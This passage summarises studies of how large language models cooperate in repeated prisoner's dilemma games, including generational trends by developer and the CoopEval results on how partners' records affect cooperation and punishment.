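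Results for one model may not hold for its successor. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The models also seem to cooperate for different reasons. In games with a known last round, Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated 57% of the time in that round, when the partner could no longer respond. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round, then always defected. Newer models have since replaced many of those in all these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

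### Judging strangers by their record

A player who changes partners every round cannot punish or reward the same partner later, but it can look up how a new partner treated others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model was told to maximise its own points. The prisoner's dilemma they played has a dilemma strength of b = 1, so a cooperator gives up 1 point and its partner gains 1 + b = 2. The average payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates, so subtracting 1 from it gives the cooperation rate.

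| What a model sees | Does the game continue? | Average payoff | Implied cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 1.10 | 10% |
| The last three rounds with the same partner | Yes | 1.77 | 77% |
| A new partner's last three rounds | Yes | 1.41 | 41% |
| The same, plus the records of that partner's earlier partners | Yes | 1.36 | 36% |

The first row is not a fair baseline for observation, because those models lacked both observation and future rounds that their choices could affect. In the other rows, which are easier to compare, models cooperated much more when they met the same partner again than when they saw a stranger's record, although they could look back three rounds in both conditions.

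The last two rows differ only in information, and the fuller record did not help. The difference of 0.05 is too close to the margin of error to show that the fuller record did harm. In theory, a fuller record should help because it includes the histories of a player's earlier partners, which show whether the player was punishing a known defector. On a short record, that player looks like an ordinary defector. Tewolde and colleagues prove that sufficiently complete records can sustain cooperation through threats that players would have reason to carry out. For records without the earlier partners' histories, they prove only a weaker result, in which players may have no reason to carry out the threats.

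The models used the records mostly to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Because players have no record only in the opening round, this difference may reflect a decline in cooperation after the game begins rather than distrust of a good record.
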